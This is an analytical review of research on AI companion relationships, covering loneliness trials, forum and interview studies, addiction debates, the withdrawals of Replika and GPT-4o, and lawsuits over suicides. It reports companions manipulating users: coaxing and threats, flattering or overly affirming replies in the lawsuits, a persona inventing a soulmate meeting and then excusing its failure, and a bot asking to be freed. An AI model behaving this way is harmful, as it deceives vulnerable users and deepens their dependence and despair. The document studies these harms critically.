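In a much larger French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose among those who talked to an AI, and their satisfaction with life fell. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI users ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The AI users still rated the conversations as enjoyable.

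A five-minute chat is too short to displace an evening with friends. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may have reinforced grievances or prolonged brooding, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. The trial did not test this explanation.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for fourteen days and the others for one day, and blocked more than thirty AI services in their browsers. Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt that they had more support. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change measurably.

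Companionship is unlikely to explain this result, because 84 percent of these users mainly used ChatGPT to get things done, and only 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked family members for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. Such small requests seem to have kept them in touch with people. A chatbot may therefore displace human contact even if its users don't become attached to it, and a companion that also handles practical questions could displace contact both through attachment and by replacing these requests.

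Uneven dropout may have biased the trial's results. About 14 percent of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining and the one-day group less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the effect would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this as far as their data allowed and got similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for two weeks may have wanted to believe that it helped them.

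### Why the trials disagree about loneliness

Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial compared.

| What participants did | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-minute talk with an empathetic chatbot | Before the talk | Fell |
| Two weeks of texting a supportive chatbot | Writing a journal | No difference |
| Three weeks of Replika | Word games | No difference |
| Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model | A relationship-avoiding model | No difference |
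| 28 days of ChatGPT on personal topics | ChatGPT on impersonal topics | No difference |
| 28 days of personal talks with an AI | Life as usual | Rose |
| Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Fell |

In two of the trials that found no difference, everyone talked to an AI every day. If daily chats with any model make people slightly lonelier, both groups would have become lonelier, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. The French trial could detect such an effect because its other group carried on as usual. But its result is harder to interpret, because the AI users also had to dwell on their personal lives every day. A third group that wrote about the same things in a diary would have shown whether the AI caused the difference. The Canadian trial did have a journal group, and the chatbot was no worse than the journal.

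The trials also differ in size. With about 78 people in each group at the end, the Replika trial could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or larger. The French trial could detect one about a tenth as large. If Replika raised or lowered loneliness by as much as giving up ChatGPT did, Guingrich and Graziano would probably not have detected it.

Trial length explains the clearest contrast in the results, between relief straight after a conversation and no improvement after weeks. It doesn't explain why some month-long trials found harm and others found none. A month is also short for a relationship. In the trial where people gave up AI, those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, while daily minutes of use made no difference. This hints that some effects take a year or more to build up, though early adopters may differ from other people in other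 ways.

Most of these trials gave an AI to people who had not asked for one, and such people benefited less in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. Someone who seeks out a companion may therefore benefit more than the French adults who talked to a chatbot at a researcher's request. The trial that took AI away did study people who had chosen to use it, but it recruited only those willing to stop for $40 a week. Someone in love with a companion would probably refuse, or would miss it throughout the two weeks.

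## Surveys and interviews with people in relationships with AI

Nearly everyone in the trials talked to an AI because a researcher had asked them to. People who chose an AI partner themselves have described the relationship in forums, interviews and surveys, often after months or years. Their accounts include love, which researchers can't randomly assign, but usually lack a comparison group.

### What members of an enthusiasts' forum write

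In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum that had over 27,000 members at the time. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify each post on 19 points, such as how the relationship began and whether the writer seemed better or worse off for it.

In 6.5 percent of the posts, the writer had set out to find a companion, and in 10.2 percent the relationship had grown out of something else, most often practical work. The model found a clear overall benefit in 25.4 percent of posts, a clear overall harm in 3 percent, and signs of emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5 percent.

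These figures are shares of posts, not users, and most posts don't address the point in question. Only 16.7 percent explain how the relationship began, and about two in five of those describe a deliberate search. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that 72.1 percent of users are single, but that figure is also a share of posts, and it includes every post that doesn't mention a human partner. The classification is rough as well. When a second model sorted the same posts, its labels overlapped with Claude's by only about half on questions that allowed several answers, such as which harms a post mentioned.

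Members may also have a reason to describe their relationships as accidental. In introductions, they repeatedly stress that they never went looking for an AI partner, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues observe that this presents them as rational people who happened to find love.

The posts vary widely. One member with borderline personality disorder finds talking to people exhausting, and wrote that the companion gave them energy for human friends. Another compared choosing an AI over a man to choosing filet mignon over a hot dog found on the ground. A third had felt ashamed and empty throughout, and wrote, "Since I started, I never liked what I was doing." That sounds like wanting without liking, though it is only one person's post.

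Members of such a forum are not typical users, because people who enjoy something are more likely to join a group about it. Suppose 1,000 people try a romantic companion: 100 are delighted, 700 lose interest, and 200 come to regret it. If 30 of the delighted, 7 of the bored and 4 of the regretful join a forum, then 73 percent of its members are delighted, compared with 10 percent of everyone who tried the app. Members also vote on one another's posts, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues could collect only the most popular ones. A group for people trying to quit would have the opposite bias, with too many regretful users.

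In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used several language models to code 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Only 45 percent were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured posts about relationships.

### How the romances begin, deepen and end

Interviews can cover a relationship from its start, which a single post rarely does. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) returns to the 16 young adults whose AI companions' coaxing and threats the pair had described elsewhere. Ten were still in the relationship when interviewed.

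Most participants had started their relationship with an AI at a difficult time, when they were lonely at university, on bad terms with their family, frightened of an exam or getting over a breakup. Others wanted to try out a fantasy, and several had seen somebody else's AI companion on TikTok or YouTube.

Sometimes the user courted the AI. One 18-year-old woman told her companion on DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese assistant, that she loved him. He gently turned her down for three or four days, telling her to love someone in the real world, and then accepted. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI proposed to a companion who refused, and courted her until she accepted. Neither case fits the idea of a product seducing its user, although both models may have eventually accepted because they were trained to please people.

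The relationships deepened because the companion was always available and required little of participants, several of whom were relieved not to be burdening their friends. One woman's chats grew from about two hours to the whole day, and she skipped classes to keep talking.

Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their companion, and seven broke up with it. Some were frustrated by lost memories or a changed model. Others stopped needing the companion, like the 18-year-old man who had used his to relieve stress during exams. Four of the six relationships that ended lasted no more than three months, while all ten continuing ones had lasted longer. Many AI romances may therefore end early, but a sample of 16 people is too small to show this.

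One woman's account includes both displacement of human relationships and practice for them. She began confiding in a Replika companion before a mathematics exam, and soon spent every night texting it instead of calling her friends. She had to put her phone in a drawer to study. She ended the relationship because the companion could discuss a film but couldn't watch one with her. Yet she credits its pep talks with giving her the confidence to make many good friends at college. Her survey answers would have shown withdrawal from her friends during the exam period, but might have shown a benefit a few months later.

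The interviews also contain some of the most direct descriptions of changed preferences. A 20-year-old woman who had never been in a relationship said that her companion, a fictional professor, had taught her what it means to love someone. She now thinks she could accept a marriage arranged by her family, even one without love, because she has already had an ideal relationship with the professor. Another woman said that her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that". One man had come to want a partner who was "a little more obedient".

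Other changes are more welcome. One woman now wants a boyfriend who listens, which her last one never did. Several people said they had learned to talk about their feelings before losing their temper. One woman became more patient with other people's anger but found it harder to comfort them, so one person's social skills can improve in some ways and get worse in others.

In the interviews, some users believe that the AI changed what they want from people, and most of Chen and Hiniker's participants still thought the relationship had been good for them overall. But nobody can know from memory what they would have wanted without the companion. The woman who would accept a loveless marriage, for example, might have reached the same view anyway from watching her father cheat.

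That verdict can be hard to assess even when it is sincere. One man stopped his medication and therapy after his companion helped him manage his stress. He reports much less anxiety, but Chen and Hiniker point out that patients should usually make such decisions with their therapist.

### Why a link between use and loneliness is hard to read

Surveys can reach far more people, but most question each person only once. Suppose a survey of 1,000 adults finds that 60 of the 100 companion users are lonely (60 percent), compared with 140 of the 900 non-users (about 16 percent). At least three histories could have produced these numbers.

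| What happened | Lonely users before they started | Lonely users now |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people chose companions, which had no effect | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Users started out like everyone else, and companions made many lonely | 16 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Very lonely people chose companions, which helped some of them | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

A single survey can measure only the last column. The companion has no effect in the first history, harms 44 people in the second and helps 20 in the third.

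Several published correlations can be explained in more than one way. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, cite a survey of 404 people in which longer chatbot sessions went with more problematic use, which went with more loneliness. They suggest that intense use may make loneliness worse, but lonely people may equally talk for longer. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, describes a survey of people who had used AI friendship apps. Those who relied on the apps too much were lonelier and more afraid of being judged, but they also felt that the AI relationship did more for their wellbeing. The app may have harmed these people without their noticing, or they may have had few other sources of comfort.

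*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study in Psychological Science, repeatedly surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. When the study used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later change in connection.

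Both could be true, with lonely people turning to chatbots and becoming somewhat lonelier. But the result depends on the measure, and the evidence that loneliness leads to use comes from the more stable measure. Even when a study follows people over time, something other than the chatbot may explain the change. A man whose marriage is failing may download a companion in spring and be lonelier by autumn because his wife has left. Random assignment avoids this problem, and the French trial found a rise in loneliness, so the possibility that chatbots make people lonelier is worth taking seriously.

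The year-long study covered social chatbots in general. There is less evidence on romantic ones, and none of these surveys can show whether an AI partner causes depression or harms a marriage. Willoughby and colleagues surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 about romantic AI once and did not follow up with them. Andree Hartanto, a psychologist who co-wrote a systematic review of romantic AI companionship, told Singapore Management University that rigorous research "is still catching up".

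### Reliance and overreliance

Chat logs show what people did, which they may misremember in a survey. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika donated. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and don't consider it a problem in itself. They call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They treat harm as a separate question, so a user who depends heavily on a companion doesn't automatically count as harmed.

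The researchers used earlier research to list 35 harms and 14 behaviours related to overreliance. They excluded conversations that consisted only of role-play, which left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people read each transcript and marked every message that fitted an item on the list. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 percent of the transcripts, and at least one harm appeared in 10.5 percent.

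The 63.2 percent sounds high mainly because the list includes some ordinary behaviour. The most widespread item was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its "life as a spy". Readers most often marked sharing one's private life. Neither behaviour is compulsive or exclusive, and it would be odd to use a companion without doing either. The behaviours closest to the definition were rare. Five users said they didn't need to talk to anyone else, and one described returning compulsively.

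These counts may also be too low. Half of the dated chat histories spanned about two and a half hours or less, which is hardly long enough to reveal a compulsion to return. Five transcripts contained 61 percent of all the marked messages, so an average over users would hide the few people who showed most of the behaviour.

Separating reliance from harm is an improvement on studies that treat attachment as damage. Nguyen and colleagues don't fully separate them, because their list of harms includes "dependency", which is the second most common harm. Some of the overlap between overreliance and harm therefore comes from how the lists were drawn up.

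They also tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically, as a company might want to do. At least one model did well enough on 12 of them. No model did well enough on the other two, saying that one needs nobody else and returning compulsively, probably because there were so few examples.

### Whether it is an addiction

Researchers who describe heavy companion use as an addiction often rely on six components of addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), and they use it to change their mood. They need more and more of it (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It conflicts with their relationships, work or other goals, and they return to it after trying to stop (relapse).

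In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. A language model extracted 8,207 descriptions of exchanges between a person and a companion. It then labelled the companion's role, such as friend (36 percent) or romantic partner (31 percent), and noted any signs of addiction.

With romantic partners, 38 percent of exchanges showed mood modification, 29 percent showed salience, and 15 percent showed strong attachment, which the researchers used in place of tolerance. Disruption of daily life was more typical of other roles, appearing in 25 percent of exchanges with coaches, 19 percent with guardians, who warn the user off harmful habits, and 17 percent with friends. This is more likely to be because people often seek a coach when their lives are already in disarray than because romantic chatbots are less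 risky.

The signs are also very easy to meet. One person wrote that they had sent their companion a picture of a burrito and were now blushing and "completely distracted at work". Agarwal and colleagues use this as an example of both salience and mood modification, but a text from a new human boyfriend could have the same effect. Strong attachment is also a poor substitute for tolerance, since a person can love someone deeply without needing more of them over time.

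A team at the University of British Columbia found stronger signs of addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which quotes first author Karen Shen, reports that addictive use is affecting some people's daily lives. According to Neuroscience News, the team compared hundreds of users' accounts with the standard components of addiction and found both conflict and failed attempts to quit. The team distinguishes people who escape into role-play, people attached to a companion and people caught in endless questions and answers. Because the team studied accounts of addictive use, the results can't show how common it is.

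Questionnaires can make dependence look very common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76 percent of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. A label that applies to three quarters of users doesn't identify a disorder. Definitions of dependence also differ. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, includes a study that treats intimacy, passion and commitment as steps towards emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

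The main challenge to the addiction label comes from a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team checked what 12 earlier studies of robots and chatbots had measured. For attachment, they required the four markers that De Freitas also uses. For problematic use, they looked for loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite conflict and real harm. The studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

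De Freitas, by contrast, believes that companion users show all four, though he concedes that his evidence for one of them, the secure base, is tentative, which narrows the disagreement. The review's 12 studies date from 2010 to 2025 and are not an exhaustive set, and some concern physical robots. The team had lost its original search records and had to recheck the included studies. The review can show that those studies did not prove addiction, but it cannot rule out addiction among users of today's companions.

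Other reviewers are similarly cautious. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rates 16 of 22 empirical studies of chatbot use and dependence as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a clinical review, notes that Replika users' anger and grief at losing erotic role-play resembled withdrawal, though clinicians could not diagnose it as that. But bereavement can look much the same, so distress at a loss does little to show whether a user was addicted or in love.

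Loss of control and persistence despite harm are better signs of addiction, and a few of Chen and Hiniker's participants describe something close to both. One woman called her relationship "an addiction that keeps me coming back" and was trying to break away. A 20-year-old man lied to his friends about his companions, hated doing so and said he couldn't stop. "Addiction" may be a fair word for such users, but these studies don't show even roughly how common they are.

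Relapse is harder to judge, because human couples also get back together after breaking up. Five of the seven participants who broke up with their companion went back. One man returned after about a year because he was lonely, and thought he would need his companions less if he had a partner or a busier social life.

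## Crises and withdrawn companions: what individual cases show

In January 2023 a software engineer described on LessWrong how he had fallen in love with a chatbot within days. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution later read the post in an episode titled *Mind Hacked by AI*. The engineer had worked in tech for over a decade and had studied AI safety for several years. He knew how language models work and thought of them as "stupid autocompletes".

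He divides what happened into stages. First, a chatbot gave him an unexpectedly good answer, and he began to relax. Then he created a character called Charlotte on Character.AI. His one-line description made her an artificial general intelligence (a machine as capable as a person) that offered "the ultimate GFE", or girlfriend experience. He expected shallow flirtation, but their conversations were mostly about philosophy, and he was delighted that she answered his sarcasm with her own. He chatted for hours without a break and missed her when he stopped.

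He then gave up his scepticism, reasoning that Charlotte was a character running on a computer just as he was a character running on a brain, so either both of them existed or neither did. Charlotte asked him whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment. He felt guilty but could not free her, so he began planning to build a version of her with a better memory. He imagined putting her in charge of a future superhuman AI and exploring the universe with her.

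It ended by accident when he restarted the conversation with the same one-line description and Charlotte cheerfully announced that she had found a potent way to manipulate human minds. He realised that the model was imitating science-fiction villains, but the announcement still shocked him. He convinced her that she was not a general intelligence by asking her to factor a four-digit number, which she got wrong. He then told her what had been happening to him, and she warned him that people often fall in love with the idea of a perfect partner.

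His expertise did not protect him. He also did some of the tuning himself. When a reply made no sense, he generated others and picked the best, much as Chai's software chose among four drafts. One commenter thought he had helped sustain the illusion by changing the subject whenever Charlotte said something odd. What he wanted changed a good deal in those few days and then changed back, and he now calls his plan for her absurd. But he was depressed after a bad year and had just left a relationship. He asks readers not to make too much of these circumstances, though they may explain a lot.

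### Replika changes overnight

When a company changes a companion for everyone on the same day, the timing is unrelated to troubles in any one user's life, so researchers call the change a natural experiment. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had gone along with sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company restored erotic role-play for users who had signed up before February.

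De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts on Replika's Reddit forums from before and after the update.

| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts a day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts a day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

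The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point around the same date a year earlier, and it fell by 4 around another Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons make it unlikely that the season or users' general dislike of updates explains the rise. The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software classed as sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness explicitly, and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

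The fivefold rise in mental-health posts is weaker evidence. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites it as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues say their Reddit comparison can't establish causation. The number of posts quadrupled, so the mix of people posting probably changed between January and February. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental-health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles. The full set of posts came from 3,784 people, while the app had about 2.5 million users. Five times as many posts asked about refunds as used mental-health terms, so many people were posting as dissatisfied customers.

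To get firmer evidence of cause, the researchers randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different updates. Users who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, against 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The rating was 39 if the company also let them go back to the old version. In a second experiment, an upgrade that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised mourning from 14 to 21, while one that let it love 600 other users at once, an idea borrowed from *Her*, raised it to 40. People may misjudge how they would feel, but these results suggest that users mourn a change in the relationship more than a change in the software.

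### A week to say goodbye

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, who studies people's relationships with machines at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. Fifty-eight users answered her open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure.

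Some users were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University iSchool, and Banks worries that such people may grieve without any support. Users who thought of the companion as a personality that could live elsewhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to that app alone grieved as if for a death. Banks had no comparison group, and the volunteers had come forward during a crisis, so her study describes the kinds of reaction but not how common each was.

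The warning at least gave people time to say goodbye. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users organising digital funerals for their Soulmate companions, and counts over 80,000 posts about the end of AI relationships in five Reddit communities. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of that paper on OpenAI's user forum, people generally found more closure when they had chosen the ending themselves. That is to be expected, since people who choose to leave have often already lost interest in the relationship.

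### GPT-4o is withdrawn twice

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. After users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored the old model within days for paying users. It withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and 6 percent did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Complaints about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to mention users' rights, but not clearly more likely to express grief. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI made the change, and would probably have followed the forced removal of any popular tool.

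Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. About 40 percent gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 percent cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, so neither study shows how most of GPT-4o's users felt.

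OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It said it was now retiring the model because newer ones had a better personality and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could still choose it. ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users in 2025, so even 0.1 percent was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

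Protesters often called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of the model generations, concludes that their empathy had not changed. It also suggests reading the protest as grief rather than as a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. Lai's figures only partly fit that reading, because a designer who has lost a dependable tool can have a rational complaint, and some people had lost both a tool and a companion.

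Changes that companies make to AI companions seem to matter a great deal to people in established relationships with them. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13 for *Large Language Lovers*. They found that these changes disrupted the relationships more than friends, online communities or public opinion did.

### How grief differs from craving

People can usually satisfy a craving with more of the same kind of thing, but they grieve for someone in particular, as the Replika users did when they wanted their old partner back. After GPT-4o was withdrawn, its users could still talk to a newer model in the same ChatGPT app. If they had wanted only a responsive chatbot, most should have settled for the newer model, but the user who had lost Rui plainly had not.

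Others could accept a successor. Rae, whom BBC News interviewed for *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), asked ChatGPT for diet and skincare advice after a difficult divorce and fell in love with a persona called Barry. When GPT-4o was shut down, she moved him to another platform. He was slightly different there, but UNB reports that to her it was "almost like he has returned from a long trip". She was still attached to Barry in particular, but she identified him with his character rather than with the model.

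Protests alone don't show whether users are mourning a companion or craving it, since people can also crave a particular product, as smokers do when they insist on one brand. If GPT-4o flattered people more than its successors did, some users may have craved it for that reason. De Freitas and colleagues measured mourning separately from disappointment, but not from craving. To separate mourning from craving, researchers could move a familiar persona to a new model for some users, give others an unfamiliar persona that was just as warm, and ask both groups about sadness and the urge to log on. Worry about the companion itself is a third motive and would need its own question. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a study of 582 earlier Replika posts in which users felt that the companion had needs of its own that they had to attend to.

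Cheng Yu's loss looks much more like grief. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) reports that she ran a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and worked until nearly one in the morning, when she would tell Airui, her AI lover, that she had finally finished. Sixth Tone reports that in July 2026 two large Chinese platforms, Doubao and Qwen, dropped their companion features as new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. Airui's last message asked for her beef stew. Her reply, telling him to wait until she got home, never went through. She chose not to recreate him elsewhere. A month later she was so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice, and at night she reread their old chats until she fell asleep.

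She had told nobody about him. Other users who fought the closures avoided the word "love" and said they were defending their digital intellectual property. Counts of public posts may therefore miss much of users' attachment, but they may also exaggerate it because, as Lai points out, people write such posts for an audience.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship and contributed to his death. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) calls a 2024 suit against Character.AI the first for wrongful death. Both companies agreed to settle his mother's case in January 2026, before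 any court had decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

Later suits concern general assistants. Cole (2026) reports in *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* that Austin Gordon died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. His death is the subject of a suit against OpenAI, and the reliance was still an allegation in September 2026.

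By February 2026, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental-health crises. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, states as fact that the replies contributed to these harms and that OpenAI retired the model in response. The plaintiffs had not yet proved that the replies contributed to the harms, and OpenAI gave other reasons for retiring the model.

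A chat log that shows a companion encouraging a user's despair establishes that the product can do so, however rarely, which no average can establish. The log may also show how it did this, for instance by discouraging the user from confiding in a parent. But it can't show what the user would have done without the companion.

Prior illness makes that question especially hard to answer. Claypool cites Replika's internal research, which found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness or divorce. He also cites Sam Altman's estimate that about 1,500 suicidal people may be talking to ChatGPT in any week. Among that many people, some would die after long conversations with ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them.

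The number of known cases can't give a rate either, or even show whether a product does more harm than good. Suppose that, in a group of very vulnerable people, ten would have had a grave crisis without a companion. The companion prevents four of these crises and causes two new ones, so eight people have a crisis instead of ten. The families of the two people it harmed can rightly blame the product, and may be able to prove it in court. Nobody will hear about the four people whose crises it prevented, because nothing happened to them. If the companion instead prevented one crisis and caused six, there would still be perhaps a handful of lawsuits, and the public record might look much the same.

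### A promised meeting at the beach

A chatbot can do harm by encouraging romantic beliefs, even if the user doesn't fall in love with it. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes how Micky Small's ChatGPT persona, Solara, gave her a date and time to meet her soulmate at a nearby beach. She waited until after sunset, but nobody came. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped the persona and apologised for misleading her. Then it became Solara again and told her that her soulmate wasn't ready yet, and she sobbed in her car.

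Small could check this prediction, and it clearly failed, but the persona offered an explanation within moments. The logs described earlier, in which people with delusions kept talking to chatbots after romantic messages, suggest that others have had similar experiences. But a press interview is a weak basis for calling a belief a delusion. A clinical case report would add an examination, a medical history and information on whether the belief outlasted the conversations. Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026), a commentary co-written by the psychiatrist Allen Frances, notes the lack of long-term data on the psychological harms of such relationships.

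### People who say a companion helped them

Some users credit a companion with keeping them alive. In a survey of 1,000 students who used Replika, cited by Claypool, 3 percent said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. That is about 30 people, more than the total number of plaintiffs in the suits above. The thoughts might have passed without the app, so these accounts have the same weakness as the plaintiffs' case, and anyone who accepts one kind of account at face value should be willing to accept the other.

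Help and harm can also come from the same relationship. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) draws on months of correspondence with Andrea, a middle-aged autistic businesswoman who had turned to a Replika companion called Xander when she was lonely. After six months, a faulty software update corrupted Xander, and she lost him.

Ayrin's relationship ended more gently. In *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025), The New York Times had profiled her and Leo, the boyfriend she had created in ChatGPT. Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* reports that the 2025 changes that made ChatGPT more flattering put her off, and that she had meanwhile made new human friends, whose group chat was busy at all hours. Telling Leo about her life began to feel like "a chore", and eventually she stopped.

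## Whether a changed preference is a harm if the user endorses it

Ayrin gradually returned to people on her own, so we don't have to decide whether a longer life with Leo would have been bad for her. A user who stays and is glad of it is a harder case. The man who downloaded an AI partner after a breakup, here called Martin, used to spend Fridays with friends and hoped to marry. Two years later, he finds people slow and tiring. He sleeps well, does his job properly and talks to his companion every evening. If he is content and would download it again, it is hard to say whom the company has wronged.

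The answer depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it. *Well-Being* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain. Desire theorists count whether people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as love or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Martin's case divides desire theorists further, because he wanted different things before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues studied a formal version of this problem and found a serious fault in every objective they tried.

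### Five ways to judge one man's evenings

Suppose Martin rated his evenings out of ten in his first week with the companion, and rates them again now.

| Evening spent with | First week | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 7 | 4 |
| The companion | 5 | 7 |

He has lost no present pleasure, since his best evenings were worth 7 and still are. A hedonist could worry only about the future, for instance that the company might close the app after his friends had stopped calling.

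By his current desires he is also doing well, but his endorsement is weaker evidence than it seems. When he says he would choose the companion again, he is comparing it, at 7, with evenings with friends, which are at 4 partly because of the companion. If evenings with friends had stayed at 7 and the companion had risen to 8, he would give the same answer, and he really would have gained something. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by asking users whether they would choose a companion again, but they could by asking how much users enjoy other people before and after they start using one.

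Martin is worse off by the wishes he started with, because he hoped to marry and has stopped trying. Most people's unease about him probably comes from this comparison. But by the same standard, a woman who planned to be a lawyer and became a happy carpenter is also worse off. The comparison also gives no reason to object to a companion for someone who never wanted a human partner. One LessWrong commenter who looked forward to AI partners asked, "Why shouldn't I prefer them?", arguing that no two people are perfectly compatible and no human has enough attention to give.

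Informed reflection looks more promising. We would ask what Martin would want if he understood how the companion had changed his tastes and could vividly recall those Fridays. But he would reflect with the tastes he has now, and might calmly decide to stay in. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that people who have known two pleasures should judge between them, and Martin has known both. Mill added that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily without use, which would disqualify Martin as a judge. That argument would also let critics dismiss anyone who prefers a companion. A fairer approximation of informed reflection would be for Martin to put the app away for a month, see his friends every week, and then answer again.

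If Martin enjoys his life, wants it and would still want it on reflection, he has lost something only if he is missing an objective good, one that benefits him whether or not he wants or enjoys it. Mutual love may be such a good, but that is disputed. Whether an AI companion could ever provide it is a separate dispute.

### Sour grapes

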